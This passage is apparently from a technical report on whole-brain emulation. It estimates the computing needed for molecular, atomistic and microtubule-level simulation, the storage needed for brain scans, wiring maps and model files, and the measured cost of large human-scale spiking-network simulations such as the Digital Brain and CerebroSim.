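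The largest saving comes from dropping the grid inside the spine. A calcium ion crosses a spine head half a micrometre wide in about 0.2 milliseconds, so for slower reactions the spine is already well mixed. Mass action for ten species in 150 trillion spines, at 0.1-millisecond steps, takes

1.5 × 10^14 × 10 × 10 × 10^4 = 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s,

or 1.5 × 10^19 if only active synapses run. That is close to what a spiking model needs if it updates every synapse at every step.

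The shortcut is riskier for proteins. Mathur and colleagues reviewed simulations of yeast in which crowding made transfer RNA, a fairly large molecule, diffuse eight times more slowly. Many synaptic proteins are also fixed to the membrane and do not mix at all.

### What simulated cells have cost

The most complete simulation of a cell's chemistry so far covers a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A, which has only about 500 genes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (2026), Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues combined several of these methods to follow it through growth and division. According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), one 105-minute life cycle took four to six days on two GPUs, about 55 to 80 times slower than real time. Fifty runs used 15,000 GPU-hours, or 300 each.

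The cell is 400 nanometres across, so the brain has about 3.6 × 10^16 times its volume. Simulating one cell in real time would take the computing power of about 170 such GPUs, and simulating enough cells to fill the brain's volume would take that of 6 × 10^18. If each GPU peaks at 10^13 FLOP/s, the combined peak is 6 × 10^31 FLOP/s, which is more than the roadmap's figure for level 9.

The figure could be too high or too low by a large factor. Copying the chromosome slowed the simulation so much that one of the two GPUs was used only for that, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute. A neuron does not divide, and it has one nucleus for a volume thousands of times larger than this bacterium, so most of the brain's volume would need much less of this work. But the model leaves out some molecular interactions, and a synapse contains many kinds of protein that a minimal bacterium lacks.

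Simulating a cell takes far less computing if the model ignores the positions of molecules. A Gillespie model of the same bacterium's gene activity took one second of computing per run, according to *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*, though it covered fewer processes. For *Mycoplasma genitalium*, another very small bacterium, *Summary of the DREAM8 Parameter Estimation Challenge* gives about one day on one processor core for a whole-cell model without spatial detail. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* gives 10 hours on a cluster of 128 cores for the same model. The cluster probably ran many cells at once, since a single run that occupied all 128 cores would have used more than 50 times as much computing as the first estimate.

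At one core-day per cell, and assuming the same volume as JCVI-syn3A, a brain in real time would need about 10^17 cores.

The compute that particle methods need depends on the number of molecules. A concentration of one micromolar is 60 molecules in a spine head, so ten species at that concentration make 600 particles. With steps of one microsecond and an assumed 100 operations to move a particle and check for collisions, one spine takes 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s, and 150 trillion spines take 9 × 10^24 FLOP/s. The grid needs about the same for the spines alone, but it averages away the randomness that particle methods keep. Abundant molecules would take much more compute, because a millimolar substance such as ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, has 60,000 copies in the same spine.

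### Simulating every atom

*AI-driven multiscale simulations illuminate mechanisms of SARS-CoV-2 spike dynamics* reports the number of operations that one step of molecular dynamics takes for four systems. The largest, a complete virus with 305 million atoms, took 8.35 × 10^12, or about 27,000 per atom. The smallest, with 800,000 atoms, took almost exactly as many per atom, so extrapolating to larger systems is fairly safe. With 10^26 atoms in a brain and steps of 2 femtoseconds (2 × 10^-15 seconds), the total is

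10^26 × 27,000 × 5 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^45 FLOP/s.

The roadmap's level 10 estimate is about a hundred times lower, because it counts molecules instead of atoms and assumes only 1,000 operations for each. Simulating the some 10 billion atoms of even one spine head in real time would take 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP/s, more than the 50-nanometre grid needs for the entire brain.

Adding processors would not make such a simulation run in real time, because each step depends on the one before. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) found that the largest supercomputers level off at about 1,000 steps a second with simple force calculations, whatever the size of the system. At that rate, simulating one second of brain time would take 16,000 years. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip*, a processor made from a single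 silicon wafer ran 457 times as many steps a second as the supercomputer Frontier by giving each atom its own core. The same speedup would shorten the 16,000 years to 35 but would require 10^26 cores.

*Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.34 trillion atoms on all of LineShine. The block of magnetic material measured about 3 by 2.4 by 2.4 micrometres, and each step took 24 seconds. A brain has about 70 trillion times as many atoms, arranged far less regularly.

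Simulations of living matter are smaller. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a molecular model of the cell JCVI-syn3A that groups atoms into beads to reduce computation. Even with this simplification, the modeled cell has half its normal diameter, and so an eighth of its volume, to keep the model manageable.

A simulation that tracks every atom can still give the wrong answer, because it calculates forces from approximate formulas. In one simulation of human cytoplasm that Mathur and colleagues discuss, the contacts between three enzymes depended on which set of formulas the researchers used.

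### Whether learning needs molecules

A memory can last for decades, but a synapse replaces most of its proteins within days or weeks, so something in the chemistry must preserve the synapse's strength as its parts change. One proposal is a switch made of proteins that keep one another phosphorylated (tagged with phosphate groups). Linssen and Koene cite evidence that storing a memory depends on making and replacing proteins, which suggests an intricate signalling network inside the cell. If these protein states are part of the memory, an emulation that omits them might lose the memory or fail to change it as the brain would.

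Simulating proteins takes a lot of compute and storage because each one can have so many possible states. A protein with twelve sites that can each carry a phosphate has 2^12, or 4,096, forms. A dendritic spine with 60 copies of this protein could contain at most 60 of those forms at once, so listing the individual molecules would be more efficient than storing 4,096 concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that an emulation might have to store data on individual protein molecules if enough of these forms behave differently.

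Randomness is another argument for molecular detail. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a model may need only the statistics, and this works well for transmitter release. A spike often reaches a synapse without releasing any transmitter, and a program can reproduce the odds with one random number per synaptic event, which adds little computation to a spiking model. This method would fall short only if successive releases were linked in ways that a few stored variables could not capture.

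The same reasoning applies to protein states, which a scan may need to measure even if the emulation doesn't simulate the molecules themselves. Some synapses, called "silent" synapses, lack one type of receptor and pass on almost no signal, yet look normal under an electron microscope. A scanner would have to detect that the receptors are missing, but the emulation could then give the synapse a weight near zero and a rule for when it becomes active.

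Even fairly detailed chemistry takes a manageable amount of computation if the program updates it only as often as it changes. Sandberg and Bostrom mention models of synaptic learning with more than 30 substances. Updating 30 concentrations once a second in 150 trillion synapses, at ten operations each, takes 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Some reactions respond to calcium within milliseconds, so the program might have to take 1-millisecond steps for 100 milliseconds after each spike. At one spike a second, that raises the total to 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, still less than half of the 2025 estimate. Storing the concentrations at 32 bits each takes 18 petabytes, over three times El Capitan's fast memory, so capacity is again a serious constraint.

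All of this depends on finding a rule that keeps what matters, and no one has shown that such a rule would preserve a memory for years. Researchers already have enough computing power to start looking for one. A single spine on the 50-nanometre grid needs only 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which an ordinary laptop can supply, so they could try Sandberg and Bostrom's step-by-step simplification on a synapse over long stretches of simulated time. The shortage of data on where the molecules are and how fast they react is a bigger obstacle.

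### The microtubule estimate

A few physicists have proposed that the brain also computes with microtubules, the hollow protein tubes that stiffen cells and carry cargo along axons. Tuszynski (2006) estimated that each microtubule stores 100 kilobytes and each neuron one gigabyte. Multiplying by 10 billion neurons gave 10^19 bytes, and assuming each byte changes every nanosecond gave 10^28 operations a second. He called the figure conservative. Using 86 billion neurons instead would make it 8.6 times as large.

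The calculation estimates how many states the protein could occupy and how quickly it might switch between them. It provides no evidence that those states affect when a neuron fires. Other cells have microtubules too, so the same method would assign vast computing power to a liver. Sandberg and Bostrom add that if a neuron had so much capacity, a large brain would seem unnecessary, especially since neurons use so much energy.

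Energy is another problem. Sandberg and Bostrom put thermal noise at about 4.2 × 10^-21 joules. If the brain performed 10^28 operations a second and each used only that much energy, it would consume 42 megawatts, about two million times its actual 20 watts. Random thermal flickering uses no energy, but it doesn't compute anything. Switching that does compute could use less energy if it were almost perfectly reversible, but no one has demonstrated that in microtubules.

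In another version of the idea, microtubules hold quantum states, and an ordinary computer would have to track every combination of them. Sandberg and Bostrom put the number of microtubules at 10^16, although the density, length and volume they list give about 4 × 10^11. If each microtubule held one quantum bit and all of them were entangled, there would be 2^(10^16) or 2^(4 × 10^11) combinations, too many for any classical computer. Their main objection is that such states should break down within 10^-13 seconds, about ten billion times faster than neurons signal. Supporters reply that some mechanism may protect the states for longer. If they were right, an emulation would need a quantum computer, and estimates in FLOP/s would not apply to it.

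## Storing the brain scan and storing the runnable model

A project to emulate a particular brain would have to store images, a wiring map and a model file. A microscope produces the images, and software turns them into the wiring map, which records each neuron's shape, its connections, and details such as the size and type of each synapse. Before a simulation starts, the simulator loads the model file, which contains the connections, their strengths and the starting values of the state variables. For a human brain, the images would take up one or two zettabytes, while a wiring map or a spiking model would take up only a few petabytes.

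### The size of the images

The size of the images depends on the brain's volume, the size of a voxel (here, one point in a three-dimensional image) and the number of bytes per voxel. A human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, imaged at 10 nanometres, contains

1.2 × 10^-3 m³ / (10^-8 m)³ = 1.2 × 10^21 voxels.

Zanichelli and colleagues allow two bytes per voxel, which gives 2.4 zettabytes. Finishing the scan in a year would mean moving

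1.2 × 10^21 × 16 bits / 3.16 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^14 bits a second,

or 600 terabits. Light microscopes can also image tissue in many colours, each marking a different molecule. Thirty colours would raise the rate to 18 petabits a second and the total to 72 zettabytes.

Two bytes per voxel is probably too many for electron microscopy, which often stores each voxel as one of 256 shades of grey. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) uses one byte, which halves the total to 1.2 zettabytes. It also assumes that software can trace neurons with voxels of up to about 18 nanometres. At that voxel size, a scan of a human brain takes 206 exabytes.

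Scanning a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres at a resolution of 10 nanometres produces 5 × 10^17 voxels, or 500 petabytes at one byte per voxel. *The Big Data Problem* (Engert, 2014) gives the same figure for voxels of 5 × 5 × 40 nanometres, which have the same volume.

Scaling up from real samples gives somewhat larger totals. The largest human sample so far, H01, is just over a cubic millimetre of cortex and produced 1.4 petabytes of images. At that rate per unit volume, a human brain would take 1.6 zettabytes and a mouse brain about 670 petabytes. The best-known mouse sample is a cubic millimetre of cortex imaged with voxels of 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, which would take about 1.6 petabytes at one byte per voxel. In *Towards 1000-fold Electron Microscopy Image Compression for Connectomics*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a project that is now imaging a whole mouse hippocampus,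 at about 20 petabytes. They expect a whole mouse brain to approach an exabyte.

A 2021 forecast put the world's total digital storage at about 16 zettabytes in 2025. At two bytes per voxel, a scan of one human brain would fill 15 per cent of that, and a 30-colour scan would need more than four times the total.

The data rate is less of an obstacle. Experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider can produce about 8 petabits a second, which filters in the detectors reduce to 400 terabits. A one-colour brain scan would produce data at a rate between these two. Physicists can discard routine collisions as they happen, but nobody yet knows which tissue an emulation could do without, so a brain scan would have to rely on compression instead.

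### How far the images can be compressed

Much of an electron microscope image is noise, which is hard to compress and doesn't help in tracing neurons. Shapson-Coe, Schalek and colleagues (2021), in *Denoising-based Image Compression for Connectomics*, removed the noise first and then compressed the images using standard formats. This made the files up to 17 times smaller with a negligible loss of accuracy in the reconstructed neurons.

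*EM-Compressor* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2025) achieved a 128-fold reduction with a variational autoencoder, a neural network. Half of the network converts an image into a small grid of numbers, and the other half redraws the image from the grid. In one version, a 512 × 512-pixel image shrinks from 262,144 bytes, at one byte per pixel, to a 64 × 64 grid of four-bit numbers, which takes 2,048 bytes.

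To test the method, the team trained the network on seven blocks of the H01 sample and compressed two others. They then ran a tracing program on the original and redrawn versions. Although the program had been trained only on uncompressed images, it outlined membranes and separated neighbouring cells without a significant loss of accuracy at 128-fold compression. With standard formats, it did about as well up to 8-fold compression and much worse beyond that.

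The team did not test whether software could still find synapses or follow a long axon. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart, so an increase in errors too small for this test to detect could still break the traces of many axons.

Yang and colleagues retrained a synapse detector on images compressed 512-fold, and it scored 93.9 per cent, compared with 94.1 per cent on the originals. At 1,024-fold, software could still find mitochondria, but the texture inside them had degraded. The decoder sometimes redrew a faint or broken membrane as a complete one, which reduced tracing errors. But it could also make an emulation less accurate, because the decoder fills gaps with what membranes usually look like, and the scanned brain may have been different there.

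Zanichelli and colleagues say a human connectome would need between 1 petabyte and 100 exabytes of storage, depending on compression. Compressing 1.2 zettabytes of images 128-fold gives 9.4 exabytes, and compressing them 1,024-fold gives 1.2 exabytes. Reaching 1 petabyte would require more than million-fold compression, far beyond anything tested. With 150 trillion synapses, 1 petabyte is about 7 bytes per synapse, so that figure makes sense only for a wiring map stored without its images.

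### The wiring map

To build the map, software first labels every voxel with the cell it belongs to. Each label needs 37 bits, the same as a neuron's address, while a shade of grey needs 8, so uncompressed labels would take up more than four times as much space as the images. *Compresso* (Matejek, Haehn and colleagues, 2017) also describes label data as bigger than the raw images. But neighbouring voxels usually have the same label, so the labels compress well. According to *Igneous*, the images generally make up most of a stored dataset.

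The finished map can be much smaller because it doesn't need a label for every voxel. Lichtman, Pfister and Shavit (2014), in *The big data challenges of connectomics*, propose a graph that lists the positions and diameters of each neuron's branches, along with details of each synapse such as its location and its number of vesicles, the packets that hold transmitter. They allow about 64 bytes per synapse, which comes to 9.6 petabytes for 150 trillion synapses. At that rate, their own example, a small mammal's cortex with 200 billion synapses, would take 12.8 terabytes, but they give 8.

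Engert would store only a few bytes for each pair of connected neurons and nothing about their shapes, which would reduce the mouse's 500 petabytes to a few hundred gigabytes. That might be enough to study how a circuit is organised. A model with several compartments per neuron would also need each synapse's position on the dendrite, which Engert's table omits.

### The fewest bits per synapse

Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking model takes up 8 petabytes, about 150,000 times less than the scan images at one byte per voxel. The model can take up less space on disk than in a simulator's working memory, because a file on disk doesn't have to be laid out for fast access.

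The file must record at least which neuron each synapse connects to and how strong the synapse is. Most connections are local, and a nearby neuron can have an address shorter than the full 37 bits. In the human-scale model by Lu and colleagues, about 71 per cent of cortical connections stay within their own region. Suppose that these all stay inside a cube 3 millimetres wide. H01 contains about 16,000 neurons, so at the same density the cube would hold about 410,000, and a local address would take 19 bits. With one extra bit to mark each address as local or distant, the average is

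1 + 0.71 × 19 + 0.29 × 37 ≈ 25 bits.

A code that ignores the order of the targets would reduce this to about 13 bits for a cortical neuron with 7,000 synapses.

The number of bits needed to store a synapse's strength depends on how many different strengths must be distinguished. If strength can be read from a synapse's size, and 32 sizes are enough to capture it, strength takes 5 bits per synapse. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* notes that estimates of the brain's storage capacity commonly presume "a few bits" per synapse. At a total of 18 bits each, 150 trillion synapses take 0.34 petabytes.

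A usable model would also need each synapse's delay and location. Storing one of 354 possible delays takes 9 bits, and storing one of 1,000 compartments takes 10. These bring the total to 37 bits per synapse and 0.7 petabytes for the whole file, not counting any variables for learning. The roadmap's figure is more than ten times larger, mainly because it assumes nearly seven times as many synapses.

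### Landauer's estimate of human memory

*How Much do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986) gives a much smaller number, about 10^9 bits, which sometimes appears in discussions of how much data a person amounts to. That is 125 megabytes, or one bit for every 150,000 synapses.

Landauer ignored the brain's hardware and worked from how well people do on memory tests. In one method, he imagined that the brain stores each picture a person has seen as a short random code, and asked how long the code must be to explain how accurately people recognise the pictures later. If someone has seen 1,000 pictures and each code has 14 bits, a new picture will match a stored code by chance about 6 per cent of the time:

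1,000 / 2^14 ≈ 0.06.

Someone who mistakes new pictures for old ones about that often would therefore need roughly 14 bits per picture. Landauer's estimates ranged from 10 to 14 bits per item.

The brain is highly redundant, so multiplying the number of synapses by the bits each one stores probably overstates how much a person remembers. This way of counting avoids that problem, but it puts no upper limit on the size of an emulation file. Fourteen bits are enough to recognise a picture but far too few to redraw it, and the code is useless without the visual system that produces it from what the eyes see. The emulation has to include that system, along with the circuits for speech, movement and everything else the tests did not measure. Landauer made a similar distinction in the title of his 1988 follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

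No one knows how to find those 10^9 bits in a scan either. Even if most synapses are redundant, an emulation has to store them all until researchers can tell which ones are.

### What the storage would cost

Collins and colleagues put the price of hard disks at about $11 a terabyte in 2023. The table applies that price to the data from a human brain imaged at 10 nanometres.

| Data | Size | Disks at $11 a terabyte |
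|---|---|---|
| Images, two bytes per voxel | 2.4 zettabytes | $26 billion |
| Images, one byte per voxel | 1.2 zettabytes | $13 billion |
| One-byte images compressed 17-fold | 71 exabytes | $780 million |
| One-byte images compressed 128-fold | 9.4 exabytes | $100 million |
| Wiring map, 64 bytes per synapse | 9.6 petabytes | $106,000 |
| Roadmap's spiking model | 8 petabytes | $88,000 |
| Addresses and strengths only, 18 bits per synapse | 0.34 petabytes | $3,700 |

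These prices cover only the disks themselves. Backups would double or triple them. Tape is usually cheaper per terabyte, but finding a particular image on it takes longer.

The disks would still cost much less than the scan. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200 million to $300 million for imaging a mouse brain. Disks for the resulting 500 petabytes would cost $5.5 million, or 2 to 3 per cent of the imaging cost. Both costs grow with the volume of tissue, so the ratio would be about the same for a human brain scanned by the same methods. Storage would become a large share of the total cost only if imaging costs fell much faster than disk prices.

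### Whether the images can be thrown away

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest never storing the full set of images. Software would process each batch of slices as it came off the microscope, keep the extracted neurons and synapses, and delete the images to make room for the next batch. Engert also expects dedicated hardware to reduce the data this way during the scan. Lichtman and colleagues point out that if processing is slower than imaging, a storage buffer smaller than the full dataset eventually overflows.

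In 2014, Lichtman and colleagues allowed 10,000 instructions per pixel for reconstructing a brain from its scan, and said that the more accurate deep-learning methods of the time needed about a million. If a human brain were scanned in a year, reconstructing it at the same pace would take 4 × 10^17 to 4 × 10^19 instructions a second. That would probably require a larger computer than running an event-driven spiking model of the brain in real time, although an instruction is not the same as a floating-point operation.

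The main argument against deleting the scan is that nobody knows what to extract from it. Lichtman and colleagues found no consensus on which details a wiring graph should keep. According to *CAVE*, machine-learning methods can extract a growing set of features from electron microscope images, including which neurotransmitter a synapse uses. Zanichelli and colleagues would keep enough raw data from early scans to show vesicles and other small structures, in case an emulation needs them.

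Tracing errors are another reason to keep the images. Experts took more than 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the automatic reconstruction of H01, and the original release included only 104 proofread cells out of about 16,000. Better software will reduce this work, but it can correct an old reconstruction only if the images still exist. Scanning destroys the brain's original structure, so if the images were deleted, an emulation of a particular person could permanently keep the errors in its first reconstruction.

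One compromise is to keep heavily compressed images, which would cost $100 million, a small sum beside the cost of the scan. Researchers could use them to retrace neurons and probably to find synapses again. The images might not preserve the vesicles and organelles that Zanichelli and colleagues want to keep, because Li and colleagues tested only cell outlines at 128-fold compression. Yang and colleagues propose also storing selected regions at full quality, which works for structures researchers already know they want. The 17-fold method would be a safer choice for the first human brains, although it too was judged by how well software could reconstruct neurons.

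Some scanning methods let a laboratory keep the tissue as well. One machine that Sandberg and Bostrom describe collects the slices on a long tape, which the laboratory could store and image any part of again later. Methods that shave or mill away the surface after each picture destroy the tissue, so the images are the only record.

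## What the largest brain simulations have cost in practice

Several groups have run spiking networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, so the level 4 estimates can now be compared with measurements. At that scale, every run with a published speed was slower than real time, by factors from 65 to several million. These factors are hard to compare because the models differ in time step, firing rate and number of synapses per neuron.

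### From a 27-processor cluster to the K computer

In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich ran a model with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on a cluster of 27 processors. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, simulating one second of brain time took 50 days, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time. The program generated each connection when needed instead of storing it, which Sandberg and Bostrom considered poorly suited to emulation.

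A year later, Mikael Djurfeldt and colleagues ran a much smaller but more detailed model of the cortex on IBM's Blue Gene/L. It had 22 million neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses, each with three state variables. Simulating one second took 5,942 seconds, or about 100 minutes, and Sandberg and Bostrom report that the synapses accounted for most of the computation.

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng et al., 2023) surveys the runs that followed. IBM's C2 simulator grew from 8 million neurons, roughly a mouse's cortex, to 58 million for a rat and then, in 2009, to 1.6 billion for a cat. The cat-scale model ran on 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory, or about 16 bytes for each of its 8.87 trillion synapses. Simulating one second of brain time took 643 seconds per hertz of average firing rate. At the 19.1 hertz listed for the model, it would run about 12,300 times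 slower than real time.

Two simulations on Japan's K computer show how much machine time depends on the software and the model. Kunkel and colleagues simulated 11.1 trillion synapses on 82,944 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), and one second of brain time took 41 minutes. In 2019 another team simulated 24.5 trillion synapses on 63,504 nodes, and one second of brain time took just over five minutes. The second simulation used about 1/22 as much machine time per synapse. Part of the difference may come from firing rates, which the survey gives only for the second simulation, and from that simulation's wiring, which depended on the distance between neurons.

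The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but relatively few synapses, so a high neuron count can make a simulation look more demanding than it is. In 2020 Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki used the entire K computer to simulate a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. The model would have about 5.8 trillion synapses, fewer than the cat-scale cortex model, if it had the 85 synapses per neuron that Lu and colleagues give for the cerebellum. Yamaura and colleagues reported that the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time, while Lu and colleagues list a factor of 416. In 2019 a cat-scale cerebellum with a billion neurons ran slightly faster than real time.

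IBM's Compass program simulated 65 billion neurons but only about 250 synapses for each. It modeled the circuits of TrueNorth, a brain-inspired chip that IBM was designing.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Time step | Real-time factor | Synapses stored? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10^15 | Point | 27 processors | 1 ms | 4.3 million | No |
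| Djurfeldt, 2006 | 22 million | 11 billion | Six compartments | Blue Gene/L | Not given | 5,942 | Yes |
| IBM cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Point | 147,456 processors | 0.1 ms | 643 per spike/s | Yes |
| IBM Compass, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | Point | Blue Gene/Q | 1 ms | 388 at 8.1 spikes/s | Yes |
| K computer, 2014 | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes | 0.1 ms | 2,482 | Yes |
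| K computer, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point | 63,504 nodes | 0.1 ms | 322 at 4 spikes/s | Unclear |
| Human-scale cerebellum, 2020 | 68 billion | About 5.8 trillion | Point | 82,944 nodes | 0.1 ms | 416 or 578 | Unclear |
| Digital Brain, 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | 14,012 GPUs | 1 ms | 65 to 118.8 | Disputed |
| NEST GPU, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point | 1,024 GPUs | 0.1 ms | Shown only in a graph | Yes |
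| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | 18,432 nodes | Not given | Not given | Not given |

### The Digital Brain

Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built the Digital Brain, a human-scale model. They described it in a 2023 preprint and a 2024 article in *Nature Computational Science*. Its neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units with four types of synapse, and the program updates them once per millisecond.

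Simulating one second of brain activity took 65 seconds when neurons averaged 7 spikes a second, 78.8 seconds at 15 spikes a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. Each simulated second used about 250 GPU-hours at the lowest rate and 460 at the highest. The team simulated four seconds of activity and took the timings from the last 0.8 seconds.

The running time less than doubled when the number of spikes more than quadrupled. A straight line through the running times at the lowest and highest firing rates suggests that about 49 of the 65 seconds went on work that doesn't depend on spikes. If the program repeats most of that work at every step, as it presumably does, 0.1-millisecond steps would push the real-time factor towards 500. Longer steps therefore account for much of the Digital Brain's apparent lead over the 2019 run on the K computer, which had a factor of 322.

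The model also has few synapses per neuron. Each cortical neuron receives 1,000, compared with about 7,000 in a real cortex, and each cerebellar neuron receives 100. At the usual estimates of 16 billion cortical and 69 billion cerebellar neurons, this would give about 24 trillion synapses, half the stated total.

It is unclear whether the Digital Brain stored its synapses individually. Lu and colleagues describe tables that list the sending GPU, sending neuron, synapse type and weight for every incoming connection, but Golosio and colleagues say that the program did not store individual synapses. The GPUs had a total of 224 terabytes of memory, or 4.7 bytes for each of 47.8 trillion synapses. Identifying one of 14,012 GPUs takes 14 bits, one of the 6 million neurons on an average GPU takes 23, and one of four synapse types takes 2. These add up to 39 bits, or 4.9 bytes, without the weight,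 so the tables as described could not have fitted in GPU memory. They could have fitted if the model had only 24 trillion synapses.

Wang and Aimone (2024) concluded from the run, in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations*, that the largest existing computers should be roughly adequate for modelling every synapse. They reasoned that the run covered about a tenth of the brain's synapses with about a tenth of the computing speed of an exascale machine, which can do 10^18 FLOP/s.

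That holds only for a simulation much slower than real time, because the Digital Brain took more than a minute to simulate one second. The share of synapses is also uncertain. Wang and Aimone put the brain's total at 10^15, which would make 47.8 trillion about a twentieth. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory would allow 5.4 bytes for each of 10^15 synapses, well short of the 25 bytes per synapse assumed earlier. If the brain has 150 trillion synapses, the same memory would allow 36 bytes each, which is enough.

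### Stored synapses and the projection for JUPITER

In December 2025 Golosio and colleagues reported a smaller network that stores every synapse. They simulated its 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. Each neuron has 11,250 inputs from randomly chosen neurons and fires about eight times a second. They let the activity settle for half a second of brain time, then timed the simulation of the next second.

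The computing centre's rules prevented larger runs, so the team estimated larger ones instead. Each GPU builds its part of the network without contacting the others, so four GPUs can build the parts they would hold in a much larger network without the rest being built. These trials measure memory use and construction time, but they can't measure running speed because the missing parts exchange no spikes.

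The trials suggest that all 3,456 nodes of Leonardo could hold a network of 35 trillion synapses and build it in about a minute and a half. Golosio and colleagues say this is about 10 per cent of the connections in the human cortex. It would be 23 per cent if the cortex has 150 trillion synapses.

The team projects that JUPITER, a newer supercomputer at Jülich in Germany with almost twice as many nodes as Leonardo, could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That requires roughly 4 billion synapses per GPU, and the team has already built 3.8 billion on one of Leonardo's GPUs, so the projected size looks sound. The speed is harder to predict because the setting that used the least GPU memory, the only one that fitted on 4,096 nodes in the trials, was also the slowest.

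The December paper contains only the projection, not a completed run on JUPITER. A completed run is easy to infer from *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, in which Tangermann wrote in January 2026 that the team had demonstrated that such a network could be scaled up and run on the machine. NVIDIA's June 2026 overview of JUPITER's work, *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like*, features a project to map the brain's cells, not a spiking simulation. No full-scale run on JUPITER appears to have been published by early December 2026.

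### CerebroSim

CerebroSim, by Feng and colleagues, has the most synapses of the human-scale runs since 2020. It simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. The synapses cannot learn, and each neuron also receives random background spikes. The main part of the run took about 48 minutes and sustained 2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

Feng and colleagues do not report how much simulated time those 48 minutes covered, so the real-time factor is unknown. They also do not report the time step or the average firing rate. They did measure how well the program scales. When they went from 144 nodes to 18,432 and enlarged the model along with the machine, the larger run kept 91 per cent of the smaller one's efficiency, or 77 per cent with start-up and shutdown included.

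The paper doesn't say whether the full run stored its synapses either. The team measured how much memory is saved by regenerating synapses instead of storing them, but only on 144 nodes. The full model needed at least 4,608 nodes, whose fast and slow memory together provide 26.5 bytes per synapse. That is about what storing every synapse would take, and regeneration should have allowed the model to fit on fewer nodes. So the full run probably stored its synapses, though this is only an inference from the size of the machine.

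The total arithmetic is easier to work out:

2.44 × 10^16 FLOP/s × 2,900 s ≈ 7.1 × 10^19 operations.

If the average neuron fired n times during the run, the simulation had 10^14 × n synaptic events, and the program performed about 710,000 ÷ n operations per event. Ten spikes per neuron would mean 71,000 operations per event, and 1,000 spikes would mean 710. These figures include the operations that updated the neurons.

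At one spike per second and 0.1-millisecond steps, a minimal event-driven program would need about 53 operations per event. To match that figure, CerebroSim would have had to simulate 13,000 seconds of brain time, running more than four times faster than real time. Instead, it almost certainly did more arithmetic than the minimum, some of it to generate the background spikes.

With 10^14 synapses, the roadmap's formula for level 4 gives 10^18 FLOP/s in real time. The nodes that ran CerebroSim have a combined 64-bit peak of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, but at the speed the program sustained, they would take 41 seconds to do the arithmetic for one second of brain time.

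### One per cent of peak

CerebroSim's sustained speed is 1.1 per cent of the peak speed of the nodes it used. Other brain simulations have reached similar or lower percentages. Feng and colleagues estimate that the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, which used far more detailed neurons, reached 7.31 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about 1.6 per cent of that machine's peak.

The Digital Brain's GPUs ran far below their theoretical peak of about 9 teraFLOP/s each. While calculating synaptic currents, a GPU reached 0.15 teraFLOP/s, or 1.7 per cent of its peak. It reached 0.6 per cent while updating the neurons' voltages and between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent while adding up incoming spikes. Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the scattered memory access that sparse spikes cause.

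Such low shares are normal for programs that depend on memory access. Supercomputer rankings usually use Linpack, a benchmark that solves dense systems of equations and keeps the arithmetic units busy. The HPCG benchmark solves sparse systems, in which each equation involves only a few of the unknowns. LineShine reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack and 2.2 × 10^16 on HPCG (Ma, 2026, *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks*). CerebroSim's speed almost equals that HPCG result. El Capitan is also about 100 times slower on HPCG, with 1.74 × 10^16 FLOP/s compared with 1.809 × 10^18 on Linpack.

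HPCG is therefore a better guide than Linpack to how fast a computer could run a spiking brain model. The fastest machines in the world reach around 10^16 FLOP/s on HPCG, compared with around 10^18 on Linpack.

### What the wiring in these models comes from

These runs show that existing computers can simulate a spiking network the size of a human brain, but none of them copied a particular brain. Some of the models have entirely random wiring, while others have wiring based on general anatomy or brain scans.

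The Digital Brain and CerebroSim use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which shows how much grey matter each small block of the brain contains and roughly which blocks are connected. CerebroSim has 19,968 blocks. A block in the cortex averages about 870,000 neurons, and one elsewhere about 46 million. The scan supplies at most one connection strength for each pair of blocks, or 400 million numbers. The model has 250,000 synapses for each of those numbers, and the program chooses the synapses at random, so a different random seed would produce a different network from the same scan.

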